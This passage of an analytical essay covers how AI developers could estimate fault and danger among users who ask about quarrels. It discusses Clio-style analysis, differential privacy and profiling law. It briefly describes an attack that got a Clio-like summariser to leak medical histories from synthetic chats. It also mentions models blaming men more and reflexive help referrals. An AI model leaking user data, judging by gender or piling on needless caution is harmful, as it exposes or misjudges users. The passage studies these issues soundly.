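Fabris and colleagues tested these methods on a similar problem. A bank may want to check whether its lending model accepts men and women at the same rate, but it may not have recorded its customers' sex. They assumed the bank knew the sex of a smaller set of people, perhaps from a voluntary survey, and trained a classifier on that set to guess the sex of everyone else. The aim was to estimate the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, not to determine each person's sex.

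They used three data sets: 45,222 people from a 1994 American population survey, 5,278 criminal defendants in Florida and 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank. The hidden attribute was race for the defendants and sex for the others. In one series of tests, they varied the mix of groups so that it no longer matched the data the classifier had learned from. The average errors in the estimated gap, in percentage points, were:

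| Method | Population survey | Defendants | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the classifier's guesses | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 |
| Correction formula | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 |
| Correction formula using probabilities | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 |
| Iterative method of Saerens and colleagues | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

The iterative method always did best, but only the survey results look good enough to rely on. In the other two data sets, the recorded facts were less informative about the hidden attribute, and an error of 17 or 19 points could hide a serious disparity or create the appearance of one. A gap between two rates is harder to estimate than a single rate, so these figures overstate the error a developer should expect when estimating the share of askers at fault. But a one-sided story may reveal less about fault than someone's job and marital status reveal about their sex.

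Corrections can also make estimates worse when the mix hasn't changed. In tests that varied only the size of the labelled set, reusing the old rates gave an average error of 2.9 points for the defendants, compared with 13.5 for the iterative method. Both versions of the correction formula did badly with small labelled sets, because they depend on error rates that can't be estimated precisely from a few hundred cases.

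The researchers also checked how well the classifier guessed the sex of individuals in the population survey. The correction formula using probabilities gave good estimates for the population as a whole, even when the individual guesses were poor and sometimes worse than chance. The iterative method improved the individual guesses slightly. When one group became rare, it missed most of that group's members but still estimated the group's size accurately.

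This shows that a good estimate of a rate doesn't require good labels on individuals. Good labels may still be possible, since a company with the same data and more effort might train a better classifier. People also sometimes use a tool even when it's inaccurate. Fabris and colleagues give the example of a method that guesses race from surnames and addresses. Its designers meant it to measure health care disparities across populations, but others later used it to pick out individuals who might be owed money in settlements over discriminatory car loans.

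### Fault has no labels

All these methods need some cases where the truth is known. The bank can get them by asking some of its customers for their sex, but a developer who asks some users whether they were at fault gets only their opinion.

If the labels come from readers of one-sided accounts, the methods will estimate how often such readers would blame the asker. A perfect quantifier trained on the forum's labels would report about 20 percent even if half the posters were at fault, with no sign that anything was wrong.

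A developer therefore needs an anchor, a set of cases with better evidence of who was at fault. The most promising anchor is disputes described by both sides. Researchers could recruit couples, have each partner separately describe a recent quarrel, and ask a panel to judge fault from both accounts. They could also ask each partner privately whether they had taken the quarrel to an AI. Researchers could then measure the selection ratio directly, without anyone reading a chat log.

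Suppose the panel blames exactly one partner in each of 400 quarrels. If 60 of the partners at fault and 90 of the blameless ones had asked an AI, the selection ratio would be 60/90, or 0.67, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 0.9. With the illustrative mix of disputes from the theory section, between 45 and 53 percent of askers would then be at fault. Without such data, the range was 25 to 85 percent, so a study of a few hundred couples could remove most of the uncertainty for the people it covers.

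The study would not cover everyone. Couples who both agree to take part are presumably on speaking terms, and a controlling partner is unlikely to agree to a private interview with the person they control. The panel would also receive two slanted accounts instead of one, although each may include facts the other leaves out. And people may deny having asked a chatbot about their marriage. The study would therefore be a reasonable starting point for estimating fault in ordinary quarrels, but a poor one for estimating how often someone is in danger.

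A company could try to find couples by matching chats from two users who seem to describe the same fight. That would give it a large sample, but it would also link identifiable people to each other and to a painful moment in their private lives.

Court records are useful because a judge or jury heard both sides under rules of evidence. But courts decide whether someone broke the law, not whether they acted wrongly, and people rarely sue over minor wrongs such as an unkind remark. The disputes that reach judgment are also not a random sample, and the studies of malpractice claims and medieval prosecutions showed that selection can favour either side. Court records are therefore better for testing whether a model can handle a one-sided story than for estimating how often the person telling it was at fault.

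Developers could instead interview users who agree to a follow-up some weeks later. By then the user may have heard the other person's side or apologised. The interview can also cover injuries and calls to the police, so it is more useful for estimating how often users are in danger than how often they are at fault. But the assistant's answer may have shaped what the user believes. If the assistant mistakenly told users they had done nothing wrong, many will repeat this in the interview, and the estimate will appear to confirm the mistake.

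People who agree to an interview also differ from those who decline. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28 percent of patients felt uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients felt significantly less comfortable than white patients. Admitting to hitting a partner is harder than stating one's race. Contacting someone about it could also be dangerous if their partner reads their messages, so the interviews would deliberately leave out some of the most serious cases.

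Expert panels can judge any sample of conversations, including those of people who would never agree to an interview. But they see only what the user wrote, and they disagree with each other, as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies did. Experts can reasonably label whether a message contains signs of danger. Their judgments about who is at fault are better informed than a forum crowd's, but still rely on the user's account.

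The least bad way to estimate fault is probably to use several anchors and report the range. A sample of couples who volunteer together and a sample of users who accept an interview leave out different people. If both gave a rate of about 40 percent, a developer could have some confidence in that figure. If one gave 20 percent and the other 60, the rate would still be unknown, and the assistant should avoid replies that depend on it.

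### How Clio analyses conversations

Even with good anchors, a developer who wants the rate among their own users has to process real conversations. The best-documented system for this is Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for analysing conversations in aggregate. A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar answers into clusters. A second model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short summary, again without private details. The system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. The clusters are arranged in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

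To test these protections, the researchers had a model look for private information at each stage in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They counted as private anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. The model found some in about 10 percent of the raw conversations and about 1.5 percent of the summaries of single conversations. It found none in the cluster summaries, the only part that analysts see.

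The correction for false flags applies to this audit too. The auditing model was right about 98 percent of 1,237 test examples. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless text, a result of 1.5 percent could occur with no private information present, and the figure for raw conversations should be nearer 8 percent than 10. The test examples were deliberately hard, so its error rate on ordinary text may be lower. The result for cluster summaries is harder to dismiss, although it depends on a model noticing everything that a determined person could use.

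Clio reconstructed the topics of almost 20,000 invented conversations with 94 percent accuracy, but that is little evidence of how well it could estimate fault. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) notes that the published accuracy figures cover topics, not judgments about a user's emotional state or a model's behaviour. It also warns that a model required to answer a question about every conversation, such as what the problem was, will give an answer whether or not the conversation supports one. "Was this user at fault?" is that kind of question, so it would need "can't tell" as a possible answer.

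The company advises against using clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a cluster's title tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in it. The company recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to estimate rates, with the system counting their answers. A developer could then apply the usual correction to the count. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, which limits its value for detecting dangerous behaviour.

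Privacy makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The results were sensitive to how the researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a category. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. A developer estimating fault would face the same problem, and would need at least a few hundred conversations from users who had agreed to let someone check the labels.

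### Can summaries leak?

Clio's protections rely on models following instructions, so they have no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that an outsider could sometimes get a system like Clio to reveal private information in its summaries. In tests, they recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the targeted chats, with almost no false results. The tests used synthetic chats and a local copy of Clio, so no real user's information leaked.

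Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users in the data it released from the outside studies, and they couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit did not rule out their kind of attack. Anthropic considers that attack too impractical to be a serious risk, but its critics think that publishing more summaries and giving more people access make it more likely. Both sides could be right about today's risk, but a two-week audit is weak evidence about what a better-funded attacker might do.

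Quoting users is a more basic mistake. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries included examples of what users wrote, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and blanking out anything that looked like an identifier eliminated the leaks, but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The filter was written to match strings like the planted ones, so it would do less well against an identifying phrase like "the dentist in our village".

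A developer who wants to know how many askers were at fault needs only a count, not a summary. A count can't include anyone's words, but it can still reveal something about one person. If a company reports that 412 users in a small town's pilot programme showed signs of danger, and reports 411 the day after one person closes their account, anyone who knows who left can guess that this person was one of the 412.

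### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Suppose a company computes a result with your data and again without it, adding random noise each time. The method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results:

probability with your data ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 1, your data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. The small number δ (delta) allows for a slight chance of exceeding that limit, and many methods set it to zero.

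One way to do this is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. A survey might ask people whether they now think they were wrong in a quarrel. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is "yes" therefore say "yes" 75 percent of the time, and those whose true answer is "no" say "yes" 25 percent of the time. No single answer proves what that person thinks, and ε is about 1.1.

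The coin works like a bad classifier with known error rates, so the same correction recovers the true share. If 40 percent say "yes", then (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) gives 30 percent. With 10,000 people, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with a little under half a point if everyone answered openly. That is a modest loss of precision for a question about fault. For something that affects 0.15 percent of people, the same sample would give a standard error almost six times the rate itself, and reducing it to 0.03 points would take over 8 million answers.

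Randomised response protects people even from the company that collects the answers. A company that already has the chats can get much more accurate results by counting first and adding noise to the total. The standard choice is Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero, with larger values rapidly becoming less likely. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people.

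Suppose a company finds that 1,000 of 5,000 sampled askers were at fault. Sampling variation gives this count a standard deviation of about 28, some twenty times the 1.4 from the noise that differential privacy adds. A count of 150 users in danger among 100,000 has a sampling deviation of about 12, also far more than the noise. Differential privacy therefore barely reduces the accuracy of a single rate in a large group. Errors in the labels, which adding noise does not correct, matter much more.

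The company must add more noise when one person can affect a count many times or when it publishes many counts. If a user can contribute 20 conversations, protecting that user takes 20 times as much noise, so it is better to count each user once. If the company publishes 100 overlapping counts with a total ε of 1, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 141. That much noise would make a table of rates useless for small groups, where people are also easiest to identify.

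Differential privacy degrades written summaries far more than counts. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system similar to Clio. It groups conversations with a private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and picks each cluster's most common keywords from a noisy count. A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone, without seeing the conversations, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

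The summaries lost a lot of detail. From the loosest privacy setting to the strictest, coverage of the topics found by a version without these protections fell from 72 percent to 8 percent, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. One conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian was grouped under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but uncommon ones such as violence at home seem likely to be among them.

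The guarantee is also fairly loose. Even at the strictest setting, the ε values for the system's stages add up to at least 4, so one conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 55. At the loosest setting they add up to at least 16, which allows a factor of several million. Liu and colleagues protect only one conversation at a time, and note that protecting everything a user has written is an open problem. Someone who writes about the same frightening marriage every night for a month would have much less protection than the stated ε indicates.

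### What counts as profiling

Article 4(4) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analysing or predicting someone's health, reliability or behaviour. Fault in a quarrel concerns behaviour, and danger often involves health, so both are personal aspects of the kind the definition covers. Whether a company is profiling then depends on what it does with the chats.

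Reading chats to compute a rate is the hardest case to classify. If a model labels every conversation before the system counts the labels, it has evaluated each user's behaviour, even if nobody sees the label. The definition of profiling makes no exception for labels that a company soon deletes. However, European data protection authorities have advised that sorting customers by age or sex for a statistical overview, without drawing conclusions about any individual, is not profiling. Inferring that someone mistreated their wife is much more personal than recording their age, so that advice may not cover it.

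A company can make this step less intrusive by separating the chats from the accounts before classifying them, deleting each label once it has been counted, and publishing only a total with random noise added. It could also avoid the step by using volunteers, as the study of couples did. For its research releases, Anthropic applies three tests from draft European guidelines on anonymous data: whether anyone could single out a person, link the data to other information about them, or infer something specific about them. A single published rate for thousands of users should pass all three, even if the processing behind it was intrusive.

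Storing a label on a person is profiling by any definition. A note on an account that says "probably the aggressor" could affect the user's later conversations about custody or a new relationship, and the classifier in the earlier example was wrong about more than half of the people it flagged. The same software can estimate rates for a population or profile individuals. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes insights about broad patterns, never about a specific individual. However, Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety work the company switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. A promise not to profile therefore has to cover who may run the system and with which settings, as well as how it works.

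An assistant could apply a rate to a person without storing any information about them, by using the same prior for everyone who sends "Was I wrong?" in the same setting. The reply may still be an automated evaluation of that person's behaviour, but they asked for it, and it would be an evaluation whatever prior the assistant used. Differential privacy doesn't protect the sender from having the rate applied to them, because the rate would be practically the same if their chats had never been in the data.

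## Arguments about applying a population rate to one person

Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" wants an answer about one quarrel, but a population rate describes thousands of quarrels. The best argument for using the rate anyway is that the assistant also answers thousands of people and often can't tell them apart.

### A thousand people send the same message

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. One passage considers 1,000 users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or trying to stay safe. The information is easy to find elsewhere, so assuming the worst would insult most of the users and barely hinder the few who mean harm. The document concludes that Claude can probably say which chemicals not to mix,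 and why, but should be more hesitant if a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making such gases, because that wording fits a harmful purpose better.

Since so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Askell and colleagues think Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. They think it should grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

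That text dates from January 2026. The online copy, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, has the same preface, although the company expects to revise the document.

The exercise also applies to disputes. If 1,000 people send "My partner says I overreacted. Was I wrong?" and nothing else, the assistant has no basis for reassuring some of them and criticising others. However it responds, it is following a response policy, a rule for answering everyone who sends the same message in the same setting. An assistant that ignores how often these people are at fault still has a policy, but has chosen it without considering who it affects.

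Claude can't observe the rate from inside one conversation. Askell and colleagues note that Anthropic sees patterns across many conversations, and they give this as one reason to let the company issue more specific guidelines. Anthropic could include a measured rate in those guidelines. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to take more care in consumer apps than in the bare programming interface, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using the apps. The same message may therefore need a different policy in each.

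### When a small probability is enough

An assistant can act on a possibility that turns out to be false (a false alarm) or ignore one that turns out to be true (a miss). If the probability is p, acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and not acting costs p × the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper policy when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

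Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the people who send a certain message about their partner are in danger from that partner. Suppose also that leaving out a helpline number is 200 times as bad for a person in danger as reading it is for a person who doesn't need it. The assistant should then offer the number if the chance of danger is above 1/201, or about 0.5 percent, and 5 percent is well above that.

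Telling the sender "your partner is abusing you" is a much bigger step. If it is false, the sender may confront or leave a partner who isn't abusive, which might do 300 units of harm. If it is true and the assistant doesn't say so, the sender misses a chance to recognise the abuse but still has the helpline number, so the harm might be 100 units. The threshold is then 300/400, or 75 percent, far above the prior of 5 percent.

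For 1,000 senders, the totals are:

| Response | Cost of giving it to everyone | Cost of giving it to no one |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | 950 × 1 = 950 | 50 × 200 = 10,000 |
| "Your partner is abusing you" | 950 × 300 = 285,000 | 50 × 100 = 5,000 |

Given these harms, any rate of danger between 0.5 and 75 percent leads to the same policy of giving the number and withholding the verdict. A developer may therefore need only a very rough estimate of the danger, which helps because a precise one is hard to get.

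The harm from leaving out the number depends on whether showing it would have helped. If only one in ten people in danger would use it, leaving it out does an average of 20 units of harm, and the threshold rises to almost 5 percent, just under the prior. Showing the number could also provoke a violent partner who reads the conversation, which further weakens the case for including it.

Rough estimates work less well for judging fault. If wrongly blaming an asker is about as bad as wrongly clearing one, the threshold for saying "you were wrong" is a 50 percent probability that the asker was at fault. The theory gives a prior between 25 and 85 percent, a range that extends well to either side of that threshold.

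### Whose rate counts?

One person belongs to many groups with different base rates, as the death rates in the first section showed. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises under every major interpretation of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) adds that calling the probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because you still have to work out which facts should constrain the belief.

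Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, quote an example from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger that shows how far the answers can diverge. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99 percent if you go by the whole crowd, 33 percent if you go by the Canadians and 10 percent if you go by the scouts. (Taken literally, the figures clear him. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both, and Alfred is the only Canadian scout there.)

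Imagining 1,000 senders settles the choice of group when many people send the same message word for word, as they do with "Was I wrong?". The group is then everyone who sends that message in that setting. But a 600-word account of a ruined wedding has only one sender, so the developer has to decide which other accounts are similar enough to count, which is the reference class problem again. A population rate is therefore most useful at the start of a conversation, before the asker has said much.

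Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions and can check them. Suppose one model uses topic to estimate that 60 percent of a large group of askers were at fault, while another uses wording and estimates 30 percent. At least one model must be off by 15 points or more. If the true share is 35 percent, the developer can correct the first model, then look for another group on which the two disagree. Each correction reduces the overall error, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of people would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

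This is a good answer for a life insurer, which finds out who died, but a developer seldom finds out who was at fault. There is more of a record when someone is in danger, but if 0.15 percent of users are in danger, all of them could be among the 5 percent about whom the models still disagree. Roth and Tolbert also accept that their method doesn't solve the problem for a single person.

### Evidence about this case

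Many people dislike using a rate against an individual even when everyone accepts that the rate is right for the group. In the original gatecrasher case, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, the organisers of a rodeo sue one spectator merely because most of the crowd didn't pay. A civil claim only has to be more likely than not, so the organisers should win, but most people feel that they shouldn't.

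Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes two similar cases. In the first, a swerving cab forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car at night. She can't see the cab's colour, but Red Cab operates six of every ten cabs in town, so the probability that the cab was Red Cab's is 60 percent. In the second, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at Summers, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five, and a single pellet kills him. The probability that the pellet was Tice's is 95 percent. Despite these probabilities, Thomson expects readers to be uneasy about making Red Cab pay or convicting Tice of murder.

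Thomson suspects that people feel these cases lack evidence causally linked to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had thrown a party for its drivers that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the swerving. Such evidence may be less reliable than a good statistic. But Thomson argues that without it, a jury that reaches the right verdict is merely lucky, and that it is unjust to impose liability on that basis.

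An asker's story, however slanted, has the causal link Thomson requires, because the quarrel helped produce it. Thomson allows that statistics can qualify too. If an employer's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, that suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer rejected a particular applicant. The rate of fault among askers is less clear. If guilt makes people ask, then fault helps cause the asking, and the fact that someone asked is itself evidence of Thomson's kind. But blameless people who worry a lot also ask, and a rate for all askers lumps them together with the guilty.

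Advice also differs from a jury's verdict, which leads directly to a penalty. Thomson argues that in ordinary speech, too, saying "I know" invites the listener to rely on you. The more the listener would lose by relying on something false, compared with what they would lose by failing to act on something true, the surer you need to be. This is the same comparison as in the threshold rule, but Thomson would object to "your partner is abusing you" even at 90 percent if the whole 90 percent came from a rate. An assistant promises less by saying "this is common in situations like yours", and nothing by asking a question. So it can use a rate as a reason to ask whether someone is afraid, but it should have something from the person's own account before it calls the partner abusive.

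A more practical objection to judging each person by a population rate is that the errors all favour the same side. If courts decided every case like Mrs. Smith's by which company had more cabs, Red Cab would pay for all of the accidents while causing about 60 percent of them. Likewise, if 60 percent of the people who send some message are blameless and the assistant tells all of them that they are, it is wrong about the other 40 percent, and every error favours the asker over the absent partner.

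### Can an estimate wrong someone?

In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if the evidence supports it. In one example, Mark has been sober for eight months when someone spills wine on his sleeve at a reception. His partner, Maria, smells it when he gets home and concludes that he is drinking again. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology for the belief itself, because their relationship entitles him to expect better of her. Basu also discusses Sherlock Holmes, who insults people with correct guesses about trivial matters because he treats them as objects to study and predict. An assistant that reads a user's first sentence and silently puts the chance of fault at 55 percent treats the user in much the same way.

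Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that beliefs in themselves never wrong anyone. Maria may instead have wronged Mark in a related way, such as by not hearing his explanation first. Enoch and Spectre also ask what happens if Maria forms no belief but her confidence rises from 10 to 80 percent. Mark would still feel hurt, yet it is hard to explain why she should have kept her old confidence when she had relevant new evidence.

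This matters for priors because a prior is a degree of confidence, not a settled belief. The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks moral considerations apply to degrees of confidence too, and that we often have a duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception. Bolinger objects to accepting a generalisation about someone, that is, ruling out the alternatives, when the evidence is too weak given the harm a mistake could do. Georgi Gardiner thinks a belief of this kind is a moral mistake only because it is a mistake in reasoning. Bolinger and Gardiner should accept an assistant that keeps a probability in the background, asks questions and readily changes its estimate, and Moss probably would too.

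Basu might object to applying a population rate to one user. But *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu, 2021) ties the idea that beliefs can wrong people to the part beliefs play in our relationships, and a user's relationship with a chatbot is thin compared with a marriage. Basu also warns that abusive partners exploit the demand for trust, for example when a woman who is cheating acts wounded because her partner asks who she has been texting. If the partner then asks an assistant whether it was wrong to be suspicious, a lecture about trust would help the woman who is cheating.

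Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about listeners who believe a speaker less than they should. In Fricker's central cases, the cause is prejudice about the speaker's identity, such as race or gender. An AI that starts with a high prior that the user is at fault could do similar damage without any prejudice. For example, a woman whose family has always told her that she exaggerates would hear the same doubt from the AI.

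One reply is that a rate for all senders singles nobody out. Another is that an assistant can only give the asker extra credence by giving less to someone who isn't there to answer. Both are fair, but neither helps the woman much if her story is true. It would help her more if the assistant treated belief and judgment separately. It can accept that her husband called her stupid in front of the children, and say plainly that this was wrong, while leaving open who was to blame for the rest of the evening.

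### Gender, topic and wording

A developer could estimate separate rates for men and women, or for questions about money and about jealousy. The case for using gender is much weaker than the case for using topic.

Basu (2018) points out in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* that an unjust world can produce evidence for objectionable beliefs. A trait can therefore be statistically informative and still be a bad basis for judging someone. Mistakes made this way also fall on the same people repeatedly. If one assistant wrongly takes a man for the aggressor, the next is likely to do the same, and he can't do anything about it.

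People who rely on a trait can also overlook better evidence. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the Black historian John Hope Franklin, a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, and a white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform, so she could have told from his clothes that he wasn't one. Likewise, a message about a quarrel usually contains something more informative than the sender's gender.

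For fault, the available gender gaps are poor evidence because they partly reflect who posts and who judges, and language models already blame men more than women for the same conduct. Danger is the harder case, because the rates may really differ. Suppose that 1 percent of the women and 0.3 percent of the men who send some message are in danger. If an AI gives a helpline number only when the risk is above 0.5 percent, only the women will get it. Giving it to 1,000 men as well would cause 997 units of annoyance, one for each man who doesn't need it, and prevent 600 units of harm, 200 for each of the three who do. The net burden is about 0.4 of a minor annoyance per man, which seems small enough to accept in order to include those three.

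The topic and wording of a message are a better basis for assumptions about its sender than a population rate is. The sender chose them for this occasion and can correct a misunderstanding, and they partly result from what happened in the quarrel. But they can also let gender influence the answer again, since "my husband" usually reveals it, and unusual grammar may reveal that the sender is writing in a second language. A developer can test for this by changing only those details and checking whether the answer changes.

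### Remembering one user

Even an accurate rate for everyone who asks a question leaves out what one person said days earlier. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain question about medication are in danger of harming themselves, and that people in danger are 100 times as likely as the others to have written about wanting to die earlier that week. If someone who asks the question did write that, the probability that they are in danger is about 9 percent.

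The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 are meant for such cases. They are short notes that carry over between conversations, and they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI says the notes are not for general personalisation.

In deliberately difficult tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI's updates increased safe responses across several conversations by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

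OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean going from 20 to 30 percent safe responses or from 60 to 90. Some of the benefit also doesn't depend on stored notes, since safe responses within single long conversations rose by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

The notes can be defended on the grounds that a missed suicide risk can be fatal and that a person in crisis shouldn't have to explain everything again. One objection is that they amount to profiling, and another is that an error in a note lasts longer than one reply. With an accuracy score of 4.34, some notes may be wrong, and the announcement doesn't mention whether users can read or correct them. If the notes came from a detector like the imaginary one in the section on usage records, whose flags were right 12 percent of the time, 88 of every 100 notes would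 be about people who were not in danger. Users who found out about the notes might also stop confiding in the assistant.

A short-lived note about danger to the user seems worth these risks as long as it leads to a gentler answer or a question, and not to a call to the police. A note about fault would be a bad idea, because nobody has checked the original accusation, the delay does little harm, and a note that someone "tends to provoke arguments" could count against them in a quarrel where they did nothing wrong. A note about harm to others is in between, since recording a threat against a partner protects the partner but also accuses the user. The cases OpenAI lists don't explicitly include people whose partner is violent, so the notes may do little for some of those who would benefit most.

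### When users learn the policy

Any estimate of who asks an assistant for advice may go out of date once the assistant starts using it. Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that change the population they are about.

Suppose people with something to hide avoid a suspicious assistant, so that the share of askers who are at fault is 60 percent minus half the assistant's prior that an asker is at fault. With a prior of 55 percent, next month's share is 32.5 percent. When the developer lowers the prior to 32.5 percent, more people at fault come back, and the share rises to about 44 percent. The next update brings the share down to about 38 percent, and with further updates it settles at 40 percent.

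If people react more strongly, the prior never settles. Suppose the share is 88 percent minus 1.2 times the prior. A prior of 50 percent then produces a share of 28 percent, and using each share as the next prior gives 54 percent, then 23 percent, with the swings continuing to grow. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain technical conditions, repeated retraining converges if the population responds weakly enough to the predictions.

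Convergence isn't necessarily good, because the prior may become accurate for those who still ask only because the others have stopped asking. Suspicion could instead drive away blameless people, who have more reason to resent it. The share of askers at fault would then rise, and the assistant's suspicion would seem to have been correct from the start.

People can also keep asking but change what they disclose. In the first section's example, a friend's remark that the sender overreacted had a likelihood ratio of 3. If people who overreacted learn that mentioning such a remark brings criticism, and start mentioning it only as often as people who didn't overreact, the ratio falls to 1 and the remark is no longer evidence that the sender overreacted.

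The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, discusses a user who says they are a nurse and asks about overdoses. Users will learn and share which claims get them the answer they want, so Mowshowitz wants a procedure that still works when they largely know what it is. A secret prior fails this test, but offering a helpline number to everyone who mentions being afraid of a partner does much better, because people gain almost nothing by pretending to be afraid.

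### Answers that need no verdict

Conditional advice can be useful while barely depending on the prior. For example: "If you shouted first, apologise for that. If he was blocking the door, the shouting isn't the main problem." Two people with opposite roles in the same quarrel could both use this. But the asker has to choose the right branch, and people who leave unflattering facts out of their stories may well choose the flattering one. Conditional advice can also become a way to avoid committing to anything. Askell and colleagues count deliberately vague answers as dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone.

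Asking what the other person would say can bring out a missing fact before the assistant forms a view. But it adds a turn to the conversation, and some users will leave before answering. It may also help only a little, since Stillwell and Baumeister's participants distorted the story even when asked to be accurate, though a narrow question should work better than a general appeal for fairness. To someone with a controlling partner, a request for his side of the story may sound like yet another person siding with him. The assistant should therefore ask about fear first if anything in the message suggests it.

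An AI can give safety information to everyone who sends a certain kind of message without making a judgment about any of them. The Men's Advice Line toolkit recommends something similar for callers whom staff can't classify. But people soon skip a helpline number that appears under every reply. If 0.15 percent of all users are in danger, the rate is below the 0.5 percent threshold, so the information belongs in replies to messages about frightening partners rather than in all replies. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when it doesn't serve the person, may generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about the user's needs. They let users who only want to vent turn such suggestions off if there are no signs of risk.

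People who ask "Was I wrong?" will often still want a yes or no, and the assistant can give one about conduct they have described. For example, reading a partner's messages without permission is usually wrong, regardless of what the partner did or what kind of person tends to ask about it. The assistant can therefore answer while assuming almost nothing about the asker. But this approach is harder on frank people than on evasive ones, because only those who mention reading the messages are told it was wrong. If users notice this, they will mention less. The assistant can reduce that effect by giving people credit for what they admit and by saying that it has heard only one side.
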